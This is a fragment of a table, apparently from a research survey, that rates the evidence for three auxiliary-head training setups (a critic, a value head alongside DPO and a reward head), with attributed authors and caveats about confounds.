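| Critic | Training on real rewards with the policy frozen | Yuan and colleagues | Moderate: collapse stopped, but other settings may have differed |
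| Value head alongside DPO | Regression on estimated values | Chen and colleagues | Moderate: one model, and the ablation also removed the warm-up |
| Reward head | Text loss on the shared layers | Yang and colleagues | Moderate: consistent gains in accuracy, but no measure of the hidden states |
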